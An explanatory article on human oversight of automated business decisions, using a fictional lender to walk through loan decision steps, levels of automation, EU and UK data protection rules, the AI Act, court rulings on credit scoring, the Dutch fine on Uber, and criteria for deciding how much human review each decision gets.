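# Human Oversight and Trust in Automated Business Decisions

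## How a business decision is divided between people and machines

Human oversight of automated decisions is the practice of having people check, correct or stop the software a business uses to make decisions. Most of these decisions are routine and come in large numbers: whom to lend to, which insurance claims to pay, which job applicants to interview, which payments to block, how to answer a complaint. Software can make such a decision alone, or do part of the work and leave the rest to an employee. Following a single decision from beginning to end helps show who does which part, and without knowing that it is hard to say who should check what.

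Consumer lending is a convenient example because its steps are easy to tell apart. Larkfield, a fictional lender, makes personal loans, takes most applications through its website, and uses a statistical model to estimate whether each applicant will repay. It also employs reviewers, who check the machine's decision or recommendation and can change it. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) is a useful source on how real banks do this. A team mostly from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, wrote this study of German consumer lending for the 2025 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The team held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders.

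### One loan application, step by step

The applicant first enters income and expenses in a form, and the lender's software adds data from other sources. In the German banks, these are the customer's own account history and a score from an outside credit agency, usually Schufa, that reflects things like missed payments and the number of current loans. Machines can do nearly all of this, but in branches, front-desk advisors help people enter their finances correctly, which matters because input errors often cause applications to fail. Online applicants fill in the form without this help. One banker complained to Züger and colleagues that the forms have no free-text field, so applicants can't add relevant facts that the questions don't cover.

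Next, software calculates a score for each case from the data, without an employee's involvement. People influence the score earlier, when management sets the rules and IT staff build them into the software.

The score then becomes a recommendation, which the German banks display as a traffic light. Green means front-office staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the score is inconclusive, so the loan officer passes the case to a risk analyst, who looks at further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system.

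Software can approve or refuse a request directly, or an employee can sign off each decision. An override occurs when a reviewer replaces the machine's output with a different decision. In interviews, German bank staff described overriding the system and sometimes bypassing it altogether. One advisor described a couple in which the husband had accepted a severance payment shortly before retiring. The money would easily cover the ten months until his pension began, but the system would always have refused the loan because the data showed no income for him. Discretion can also lead to unwarranted refusals. An advisor in the same study said colleagues turn down sound customers because the bank once had a default in the same industry. The interviews are good evidence that staff use discretion, but they do not show whether it improves lending results, because they do not cover how often either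 kind of case occurs or whether the loans approved through discretion were repaid.

The lender then tells the applicant the decision. Software can send the message and list the main reasons, or a person can read the message before it goes out or call the applicant.

If the applicant disputes a refusal, the last step is an appeal. Software can log the complaint and recalculate the score with corrected figures, while a person can hear what the form left out and make a new decision. Meyer (2024) argues in *Doing AI* that people who decide with an algorithm's help cannot contribute anything meaningful without information beyond its output. An appeal handler who sees only the score that led to the refusal will probably refuse again.

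### Rules, predictions and generated text

"The system" in this account could be any of three rather different things, and they go wrong in different ways.

A fixed-rule system applies rules that people wrote, such as refusing an applicant whose income is below a certain amount or referring one who has moved recently. It outputs a verdict or a flag. When a rule meets a case that the people who wrote it did not foresee, as with the severance payment, the system fails, and it keeps failing in the same way until somebody rewrites the rule. The banks that Züger and colleagues studied used systems of this kind. Managers said explicitly that the systems used no machine learning, but staff who worked with the recommendations every day called the system "AI", and some overestimated what it could do.

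Larkfield has a predictive model, which derives its formula from past cases. It outputs a number, such as the estimated probability that an applicant will default. Such a model is wrong about some people even when it works as intended. Among a hundred applicants with a true risk of five per cent, about five will default, and the score doesn't show which five. A model can also become less accurate when the incoming data change. Meyer's example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from search terms. It did well at first but later overestimated badly for this reason. People also often cannot intuitively follow the results of the more complex models, whereas they can look up a rule.

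Generative AI produces new text, images or code. At Larkfield, it might summarise an applicant's bank statements for a reviewer or draft the refusal letter. Its typical error is a fluent but false statement, such as a summary that mentions a job the applicant never held or a letter that gives a reason which played no part in the decision. These errors read just like accurate text, so the only reliable way to catch them is to compare the text with the documents.

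Many firms will end up with a mixture of systems. A rule can screen out applicants under 18, a model can score the rest, and a text generator can write to every applicant.

### In, on and out of the loop

In decision support, a system scores, ranks or recommends, and a person formally decides. An automated decision takes effect without a person meaningfully taking part in it.

Another set of terms describes where the person stands. *Beyond Levels of Automation*, a paper on cooperation between people and machines, treats "in", "on" and "out of the loop" as degrees of human involvement and control. Applied to loans, they come out as follows:

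- **Human in the loop.** A person must act on each case before the decision takes effect. No Larkfield loan goes out until a reviewer has approved it.
- **Human on the loop.** The system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Approvals go out automatically, and a supervisor watches them and can halt them if something looks odd.
- **Human out of the loop.** The system decides and no person watches individual cases. Somebody may still read a monthly report.

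A single lender can use all three at once, for example by approving small repeat loans without human monitoring and sending every large loan to a reviewer.

The two sets of terms do not match exactly. Suppose a lender's reviewer must click "confirm" on every case and confirms whatever appears. She is in the loop, and the lender can call its software decision support, but it is doubtful that she meaningfully takes part in the decision. The tests that courts and regulators use for meaningful participation differ from place to place.

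### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

The loop positions treat a decision as a single event, but the loan decision had six steps. Engineers faced the same problem long before banks used AI. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) by splitting the work into four stages, which designers can automate to different degrees. They wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far.

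| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | An advisor asks for payslips and types in the figures | Software fetches account history and credit score |
| Analysing it | An analyst works out what the applicant can afford | A model estimates the chance of default |
| Choosing | An analyst weighs the file and decides | Software approves or refuses |
| Acting | An employee writes to the applicant and releases the money | Software sends the contract and pays out |

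A firm can automate one part of a decision heavily and another only lightly. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives an example from data analysis in which a system carries out an action by itself once the user has decided on it, then only suggests what the user might learn from the data. Much commercial software is automated unevenly in this way. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which introduced a measure of human responsibility, lists customer segmentation and targeted advertising among the systems that do the analysis, may recommend an action, and leave the final choice to a person.

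A person who makes the final selection may still have limited control over a decision, because software can determine which options they see. Near the bottom of the ten-level scale, the computer offers a complete set of alternatives. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces the wording for the next level up, where the computer "narrows the selection down to a few". The person makes the final choice in both cases. Suppose a Larkfield applicant wants to borrow for a new roof. The software tests several possible offers against the model's estimate and discards those that look too risky, which leaves the reviewer with two options: refuse, or lend half the amount at a higher rate. She thinks it over and picks the smaller loan. The decision was hers in the sense that nothing would have happened without her, but she never saw the option of a full loan with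 the applicant's sister as guarantor, which she might have preferred.

Filtering can also happen earlier. If the software rejects the worst-scoring applicants, the reviewer never sees their cases, however much discretion she has over the rest. A form without a free-text field also limits which facts applicants can give, before any person or machine analyses them.

In line with common advice, *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) interprets the evidence as showing that automating the gathering, analysis and acting stages brings more benefit and less trouble than automating the choice itself. That may be right as a rule of thumb, but it assumes that automating the analysis leaves the choice untouched, which fails when the analysis gives a reviewer two options to choose from.

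In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that the scale has a single dimension, so more automation always means less human control. He treats the two as separate and wants high levels of both. For Larkfield this might mean software that does all the gathering and scoring, but lets the reviewer see each input, correct it and watch the score change. She would then have more automation than an analyst with a paper file, and arguably more control too. Dekker and Woods, whose argument *Discovering the Sweet Spot* summarises, challenge a deeper assumption, that a machine can take over part of the work while the rest stays the same. Parasuraman and his co-authors would probably have agreed, since they warn in their abstract that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing it. The four stages are still a good way to identify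 where a machine is used in a decision, but they are a poor guide to how the people around it will behave once it is there.

### Which human, and which loop?

"Human in the loop" began as a technical term in computing, where it refers mostly to people who help develop and train a machine-learning model to make it more accurate, for instance by correcting its mistakes. Lawyers and regulators then adopted the phrase to mean a person who intervenes while a finished system is making a decision about somebody. The European Commission has defined it as human intervention in every decision cycle, and concluded that this was neither possible nor desirable. Because the phrase has both meanings, a software supplier can truthfully say that its product has a human in the loop, referring to the contractors who labelled the training data, and a bank can take this to mean that someone looks at each loan.

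Züger and colleagues started with the regulators' picture of one person facing one recommendation, but soon abandoned it. In the banks, they found that management set the lending policy, IT staff built it into the system, advisors helped with the form, analysts handled the yellow cases and auditors checked the process afterwards. The credit agency ran its own scoring process outside the bank. Even an applicant who applies online is a kind of human in the loop, because the result depends on how well she fills in the form. The researchers see many interlocking loops and propose using "human in the loop" for anyone who significantly affects the quality of a system's decisions at any point in its life.

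The study also looked at the roles these people play. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and two co-authors had earlier listed nine, among them correcting the machine's errors, taking over when it breaks down, helping users deal with it, and being what they call a "warm body". This list did not quite fit the banks, so the study broadens the takeover role to include yellow lights, where the system hands an uncertain case to an analyst by design rather than because it has broken down. It also adds a role for employees who notice that a case lies outside what the system can represent and handle it another way. One bank, for example, processed a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave.

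Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, wants to keep the whole organisation in the loop, and cites earlier work that would include society.

The broad definition fairly describes how a bank works, but it seems to me too generous for designing oversight, since somebody always set the policy and almost any firm can therefore meet it. Züger and colleagues concede that what counts as a significant effect is open to debate. For a lender deciding whether a particular refusal may go out tonight without anyone having read it, the useful definition is the narrow one, which requires a person to act on that case before the decision takes effect.

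### The choices made before the first applicant

The broad view is right that people shape the result long before a reviewer sees it. Meyer lists the choices they make. Someone first decides whether to build a decision-support system at all, and then which data sources to use. An analyst decides which period and regions the data should cover, whether to leave out unusual times such as the Covid-19 restrictions, which records count as outliers, and whether to merge similar occupations into one category. People then choose the algorithm and its settings, how the results appear on screen, and finally what the organisation does with them. Analysts often make these choices without stating them or testing alternatives.

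The choices people make when they analyze data can change the result. Meyer cites an experiment in which 29 teams used the same football data to test whether players with darker skin get more red cards. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. About two-thirds found a significant effect in the expected direction, and the rest did not. These were researchers testing a hypothesis, so the experiment does not show how much two credit models built from the same records would differ, but it makes it hard to believe that the data alone determine the answer. Choices that look sensible can also be wrong. One study that Meyer cites found that including race in a college admissions algorithm can make admissions both more equitable and more efficient, even though leaving it out seems fairer.

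The people who build a system also want it to succeed, because they have put a lot of work into it. Meyer worries that they may keep adjusting the analysis until it gives the results they expected.

Each refusal that a reviewer at Larkfield looks at results from many decisions by colleagues she may never have met. Perhaps one of them dropped the pandemic months from the data two years ago, for good reasons. The model would then have few examples of restaurant owners whose income collapsed and recovered. The score for the restaurant owner she is reviewing would therefore deserve less confidence than the others in her queue, but nothing on her screen would show this.

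## What the law requires before a decision is automated

In the EU and the UK, the main rules on automated decisions are in data protection law. They apply when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on that person, and nobody meaningfully took part in it. The firm then has to work out what safeguards it owes. These three conditions come from *What is ADM?*, a guide to automated decision-making (ADM) by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. The rules apply whether or not the software uses AI, so they could cover the fixed-rule systems in the German banks as well as Larkfield's predictive model.

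### The European rule and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, as when an agency withdraws a benefit. Refusing a loan doesn't usually have a legal effect, because nobody has a right to a loan, but the GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision Article 22 covers.

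Although the article describes a right, the EU's Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition, so a firm can break it even if no customer objects. A firm may automate such a decision only if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to health data and other sensitive categories.

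For a lender, the contract exception matters most, and its meaning is disputed. An online lender might argue that automation is necessary because instant loans require instant decisions. European regulators have read "necessary" narrowly, so the exception does not apply if the firm could reasonably decide in a less intrusive way. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording, under which automation could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The existing wording still binds firms unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments approve the change.

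### A score can be the decision

Many lenders buy credit scores from outside agencies, which raises the question of whether the lender or the agency makes the decision. The Court of Justice answered this in December 2023 in a case about Schufa, the German agency whose scores the banks in the previous section used. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked Schufa what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. Schufa explained only its general method, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its clients made the decisions.

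The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the law. The agency could say that it decides nothing, and the lender could not explain the score because it would not know how the agency had reached it.

The ruling leaves open how strongly a lender must rely on a score to be covered. A bank that treats a poor score as decisive is clearly covered, one whose analysts often depart from the score probably is not, and many lenders will fall in between. A firm cannot rely on the fact that an employee formally makes the decision after software calculates the score. It has to examine how much the employee's decision depends on the score in practice.

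In February 2025 the same court ruled on what explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither the formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough. The judges suggested that an agency might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. An agency that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

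### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software block drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national regulators work together, summarises the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. When Uber's systems flagged a driver for suspected fraud, they temporarily deactivated the account. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to a permanent one. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

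The software flagged drivers for suspected fraud based on how they drove. Sterling gives two examples in the Reuters report *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*: the software flagged some drivers for apparently taking needless detours to inflate the fare, and others for apparently accepting trips they did not intend to complete. A person reviewing either case might have asked whether a road was closed or a passenger never appeared.

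The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The French regulator, CNIL, received the complaint in 2020, and the Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) also lists two earlier Dutch fines on Uber: €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

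This time the Dutch authority found that Uber had violated the prohibition in Article 22 and had told drivers less about the automated decisions than Article 13 requires. CNIL reports that the authority based the Article 22 finding on the complete absence of human intervention. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

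Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also argued that few drivers were affected, citing 126 deactivations in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, so it is little help in judging how many drivers lost income to a temporary block.

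The fine is large because European regulators can charge up to four per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Rijo calculates from Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion that the fine was a little under half the maximum. The EDPB reports that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and that there is no final court decision yet.

Even if the fine is upheld, it will not settle how closely an employee must review each case. The authority found that nobody had looked at the cases at all, so a firm whose employee glances at each one and presses "confirm" would learn that omitting human review is expensive, but not whether its own review is adequate.

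### The AI Act's separate duties

Duties under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, depend mainly on what a system is for. They apply to high-risk systems even if a person makes the final decision. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants.

Article 14 requires the system's provider, usually the company that developed it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it.

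Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A lender that develops and uses its own credit model would have both the provider's duties and the user's. The law doesn't limit how many cases a reviewer may handle in an hour, but the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, offers a practical checklist for human oversight.

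These duties were to apply to credit and recruitment systems from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The delay does not affect the GDPR, so a lender that automatically refuses people credit must still comply with Article 22.

### The UK's move from prohibition to safeguards

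The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 on automated decisions with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026. They are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so the old rule still governs a refusal made in January 2026.

Article 22A defines the terms, and Article 22B restricts decisions that use special category data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. Article 22C sets out the safeguards, and Article 22D lets ministers make further rules, for instance on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The old requirement for a contract, legal authority or explicit consent now applies, in modified form, only to special category data. For other data, a firm may automate significant decisions if it has an ordinary lawful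 basis for using the data and provides the safeguards. It cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a new basis that covers certain purposes approved in advance as in the public interest.

The law requires four safeguards, which the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) covers. The firm must give people information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the result. A firm that buys the software from somebody else still has these duties. Mondaq, a publisher of law firms' articles, explains that they fall on the organisation that uses the output to decide about a person. It gives the maximum fine as £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

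The UK rules for businesses cover favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones. The parallel provisions for law enforcement in the *Data Protection Act 2018* apply only to adverse effects, but the business rules do not contain the word "adverse". An automatic approval could therefore be a significant decision, for instance when software grants a loan at a rate the borrower will struggle to pay.

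### A draft test of meaningful involvement

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on how it interprets the new articles. The most relevant chapter, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), begins with the meaning of "decision". The ICO counts a conclusion that a system reaches by evaluating personal information, but not the mere application of a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts.

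That distinction is harder to apply to lending than to payment cards. If applying a rule is not a decision, a UK applicant in the position of the German couple with the severance payment might have no right to human intervention. The ICO could reply that a system which combines many rules into a verdict is evaluating the applicant. That seems the better reading, but the draft doesn't define when applying rules becomes evaluation. Similarly, when Uber blocked every driver whose rating fell below a set figure, the Dutch authority treated this as an automated decision, although it looks much like applying a rule.

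The draft then sets out what a person should do for their involvement to be meaningful:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

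The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, and the firm should record how the reviewer was involved. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Under the draft, approvals with a human only on the loop therefore still count as solely automated.

The ICO also excludes people who only design the system or enter the data. This rules out several of the people Züger and colleagues counted as humans in the loop, such as IT staff and front-desk advisors, because they do not reconsider a case after the system has assessed it.

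Two of the draft's examples show the difference between meaningful human involvement and a solely automated decision. In one, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. The ICO considers this meaningful involvement. In the other, a bank's software sets a customer's credit limit from spending habits and repayment history, and nobody looks at the case unless the customer complains. This decision is solely automated because any human review happens after the bank has applied it.

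The ICO's guidance is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and in July the ICO listed the guidance as still being drafted, with publication due in winter 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still describes the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice should follow in 2027, according to Mondaq, and courts will have to take it into account where relevant. The code will also draw on a separate call for evidence on AI agents, which Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) describes.

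### What the UK regulator found in recruitment

The ICO published a report on automated hiring together with the draft. It had spoken to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Employers used software to score CVs and written answers, assess candidates through games and psychometric tests, and evaluate the language and tone of video interviews. Most of this happened early in the process, before candidates met anyone.

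Many employers described their tools as decision support, but the ICO's *Key findings* conclude that some of these tools could be making the decisions. The regulator noticed a tension between saving time with software and meaningfully involving a person in each decision about each candidate at each stage. This tension was most noticeable when employers rejected candidates.

In one of the report's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles and asks eligible candidates to take an online assessment. If a recruiter needed five minutes to review each application properly, reviewing all of them would take over 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The obvious way to save that time is to review only the candidates with the best scores, but then nobody reviews the rejections, which are the decisions that hurt people most.

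Because employers mistakenly thought they were not making automated decisions, they had not put the required safeguards in place, and their privacy notices often gave only general information about the tools. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO considers a good basis for those safeguards. The ICO also accepts that yes-or-no screening questions, such as whether an applicant may legally work in the UK, do not count as decisions in this sense.

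The findings come from employers who agreed to take part, and the regulator did not examine what happened to the candidates. The findings show that firms can sincerely misjudge whether a human is making the decision, but not how common this is across the economy or how many good applicants were rejected.

### California and Colorado

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22. Federal credit law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons, whether a person or a machine made the decision, but it does not require a person to take part. Some states have stricter rules.

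Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on automated employment decisions in October 2025, but in September 2026 California adopted a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. The law concerns a firm's own workers, so at Larkfield it would matter to the HR department, not to borrowers.

California's privacy agency has also issued rules on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. For example, a firm need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. None of these duties apply if a human is properly involved, meaning someone who knows how to interpret the output,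 analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This is close to the ICO's draft test. The rules will affect lenders less than the list of areas suggests, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy act.

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. It required firms to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to offer people an appeal against adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 so they could revise it. A lender there should check the current statute and its start date before preparing to comply, because the 2024 text can no longer be relied on.

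### Larkfield's answers

Suppose Larkfield lends in Germany and the UK and handles applications in four ways. The table shows its likely legal position for each, under Article 22 in Germany and under the ICO's draft in the UK.

| How Larkfield decides (illustrative) | Germany | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses low-scoring online applicants | Automated; Larkfield needs an exception, probably contract | Automated; allowed with the four safeguards |
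| Software approves small repeat loans while a supervisor watches | Probably automated, if the effect is significant | Automated, if the effect is significant |
| A reviewer confirms each refusal within seconds | Probably automated, because the score settles the matter | Probably automated, because she does not assess the case |
| A reviewer studies the file and can change the result | Outside Article 22, unless she relies strongly on the score | Outside the rules, if she meets the draft's criteria |

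Every refusal on this list concerns a person and significantly affects their finances, so the first two questions rarely help Larkfield. Whether a refusal counts as automated depends almost entirely on what the reviewer does. If she decides without opening the file, Larkfield should treat the refusal as automated, whatever her job title.

Larkfield also needs to check the data. It might use generative AI to summarise bank statements, which can show payments to a clinic or a church. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* reports the regulator's view that even an uncertain inference about someone's health can count as special category data if a firm uses it to infer or act on that characteristic. The guidance concerned advertising, but the same reasoning would apply to a loan. Larkfield would then need explicit consent, or a substantial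 public interest combined with a contract or legal authority, so it is simplest to keep such inferences out of the model.

A refused applicant in Germany can ask Larkfield for an explanation. Larkfield could tell her that the software used her income, her current loans and two missed payments, and that it would have approved the loan without the missed payments. After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, it shouldn't send her the model's coefficients. Larkfield must be able to rerun her case with different figures to know that the missed payments changed the outcome, so it has to plan for this when it builds the system.

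### Protection or token review?

The Uber decision illustrates the case for these rules. Drivers lost their income because of an automated conclusion about them, and a person who checked it first might have caught the mistake. Requiring human involvement also makes someone in the firm answerable for the result.

The most serious objection is that the law rewards firms for adding a person who does nothing useful. In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner, a researcher on technology and human rights, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which a human merely rubber-stamps automated output. His examples include content moderation on social media and border searches based on airline passenger data. Rules written for purely automated decisions may not apply once a person has signed off, so the people affected can lose those protections without getting a real review. The employee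 who signed off may also be blamed for a decision she had little power to change.

The ICO warned in 2019 that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). The Schufa ruling addresses the same problem by focusing on how strongly the final decision depends on the score. Nominal human review is therefore no longer enough in law, but the ICO's impact assessment for the 2026 draft refers to evidence that firms apply meaningful involvement inconsistently, and the recruitment findings suggest the same.

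The UK's reform may reduce the temptation to claim that a person made an automated decision. Under a prohibition, a firm that admits to automating a decision may have to stop, so it has a lot to gain from that claim. Under the new UK rules, it can admit to automation and provide the safeguards, which may well cost less than employing people to approve decisions as a formality. But most applicants will meet a human only if they ask to after a refusal. Some won't know that they can, and those who do may reach an appeal handler who sees only the score. The AI Act avoids part of the problem by requiring competent oversight whether or not a person formally decides, but those duties will not apply to lenders until December 2027.

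Compliance with all of these rules is also hard to prove. If Larkfield's reviewer agrees with the software in 98 cases out of 100, she may be barely checking its output, or she may be checking carefully and finding that it is usually right. A regulator can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

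## Choosing how much oversight each decision gets

The law requires safeguards for some decisions, but it doesn't tell a firm how to spread its reviewers' time over all of them. Suppose Larkfield has five reviewers, each with six hours a day for casework, and a careful review takes ten minutes. Together they can review 180 cases a day. If Larkfield makes 1,200 decisions a day, counting fee refunds, supplier invoices and fraud checks as well as loans, it can review 180 of them properly or spend a minute and a half on each. (All these figures are illustrative.)

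The usual advice is to decide, before any case arrives, whether a person should be in, on or out of the loop for each type of decision. It works better to define these types by outcome than by process. Larkfield's approvals and refusals come from the same model, but a wrong approval mostly costs Larkfield money, while a wrong refusal denies the applicant a loan and Larkfield may never notice.

### The criteria

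The first consideration is how much harm a wrong decision would do, and to whom. A review takes about as long whether the mistake would lose someone five pounds or their job, so it achieves more where the harm is greater. PDPC's *Responsible AI made easy for organisations* (2020), a short guide from Singapore's data protection regulator, bases the level of human involvement on how severe and how probable the harm is. It gives the example of software that recommends products. A bad recommendation isn't a serious problem, because the customer can ignore it, so the firm could let the software run without human oversight.

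A firm should also ask whether it can undo the mistake. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* lists this factor together with the nature of the harm. The answer often depends on time. Larkfield can lift a mistaken fraud hold with one click, but that is too late if the customer's rent payment bounced the day before. So Larkfield needs to know how soon the harm becomes permanent and whether a person will look at the case before then.

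High volume and speed can justify less human review of each decision. Nobody can read a file in the second it takes to authorise a card payment, and PDPC accepts operational feasibility as a factor. But high volume doesn't make oversight less necessary, since one bad rule applied to 100,000 small decisions can do more harm than a single bad loan. For frequent decisions, someone should at least watch the totals and check a sample.

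How much oversight a decision needs depends partly on how well defined its context is, because software is most reliable in conditions its designers foresaw. Matching an invoice to an order is a narrow task with few surprises, while judging whether a restaurant will recover from a bad year is broader and less predictable.

Another factor is whether anyone will notice an error. A supplier who is paid too little will complain, but one who is paid too much may not. Mistaken refusals are even harder to detect, because Larkfield never finds out whether the person it turned away would have repaid. A developer of airline crew-planning software made a similar point to Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (*Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, 2026). He found AI most valuable for real-time recovery, where results come back within seconds, and least valuable for monthly planning, where they take weeks.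 The researchers conclude that trusting a system based on its results works poorly if failures go unnoticed.

Finally, does a person know anything that the machine doesn't? According to *Better Together*, a summary of research at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, AI typically does best alone when the data are highly complex and it has all of them. People add something when they have know-how that is hard to capture as data. The combination also fails unless both the person and the AI do better than chance. The answer to this question can override the other five. Even when a decision is grave and irreversible, a reviewer needs information beyond the model's output to improve it, as Meyer argued. If she lacks that information, the remedy is to give her more, such as through a phone call to the applicant, rather than to drop the review.

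### What the published schemes recommend

In *Automated decision-making*, published in the journal *Foresight*, Ivanov (2022) uses several of these criteria. He considers keeping humans out of the loop most suitable for quick, standardised, frequent decisions in a well-defined context where a mistake does little damage. He argues that complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and significant ethical issues need a person in or on the loop. He would leave decisions that require high transparency entirely to people. The paper is conceptual and draws on agency theory, economics, law and other fields.

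Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use a matrix to choose the level of oversight. One axis is the consequence of a wrong decision, which combines the severity of the harm, its probability and the chance of detecting the error in time. The other is the model's influence, or how much weight its output has compared with other evidence. Low-risk combinations get a human on the loop, medium-risk ones get a human in the loop, and the highest-risk ones get "human-in-command", where a person keeps primary authority and the system only gives support. Loan approval is high on both axes, so they put a loan officer in command, who can consider a recent job change and pause the system if it seems biased.

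The matrix is less precise than it looks. Elsewhere, the same paper says that credit approval typically needs a human in the loop, which is one level lower than in the matrix. The matrix also differs from PDPC's approach to product recommendations. The software chooses these alone, so its influence is high, but the consequence is low. The matrix rates this combination as medium risk, which calls for a person on or even in the loop. PDPC would leave people out of the loop, a level that Kandikatla and Radeljić don't include.

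Influence is worth measuring because it reveals which scores staff follow without thinking. But a model's influence partly depends on the oversight the firm is trying to choose. A model has more influence over a hurried reviewer than over one with time and authority, so Larkfield would have to guess how its reviewers will behave before it could rate the decision.

Bannerman, in *Redefining 'human in the loop'*, starts by asking what the firm is optimising for and what is at stake. The answers guide a choice among 16 approaches, from "circuit breaker protocols" for irreversible decisions to "feedback learning" for low-stakes automation. Asking about aims is a good addition. If Larkfield wants fast refunds, it can automate them, but if it wants to learn why customers keep incurring the same fee, somebody should read some of the requests. Bannerman uses the scheme in work with organisations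 that build AI systems, so has a professional interest in it. The main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a missile warning to be false. Bannerman credits Petrov's authority, time to think and grasp of the wider situation. That is plausible, but it is a single case, and it is famous because the override was right.

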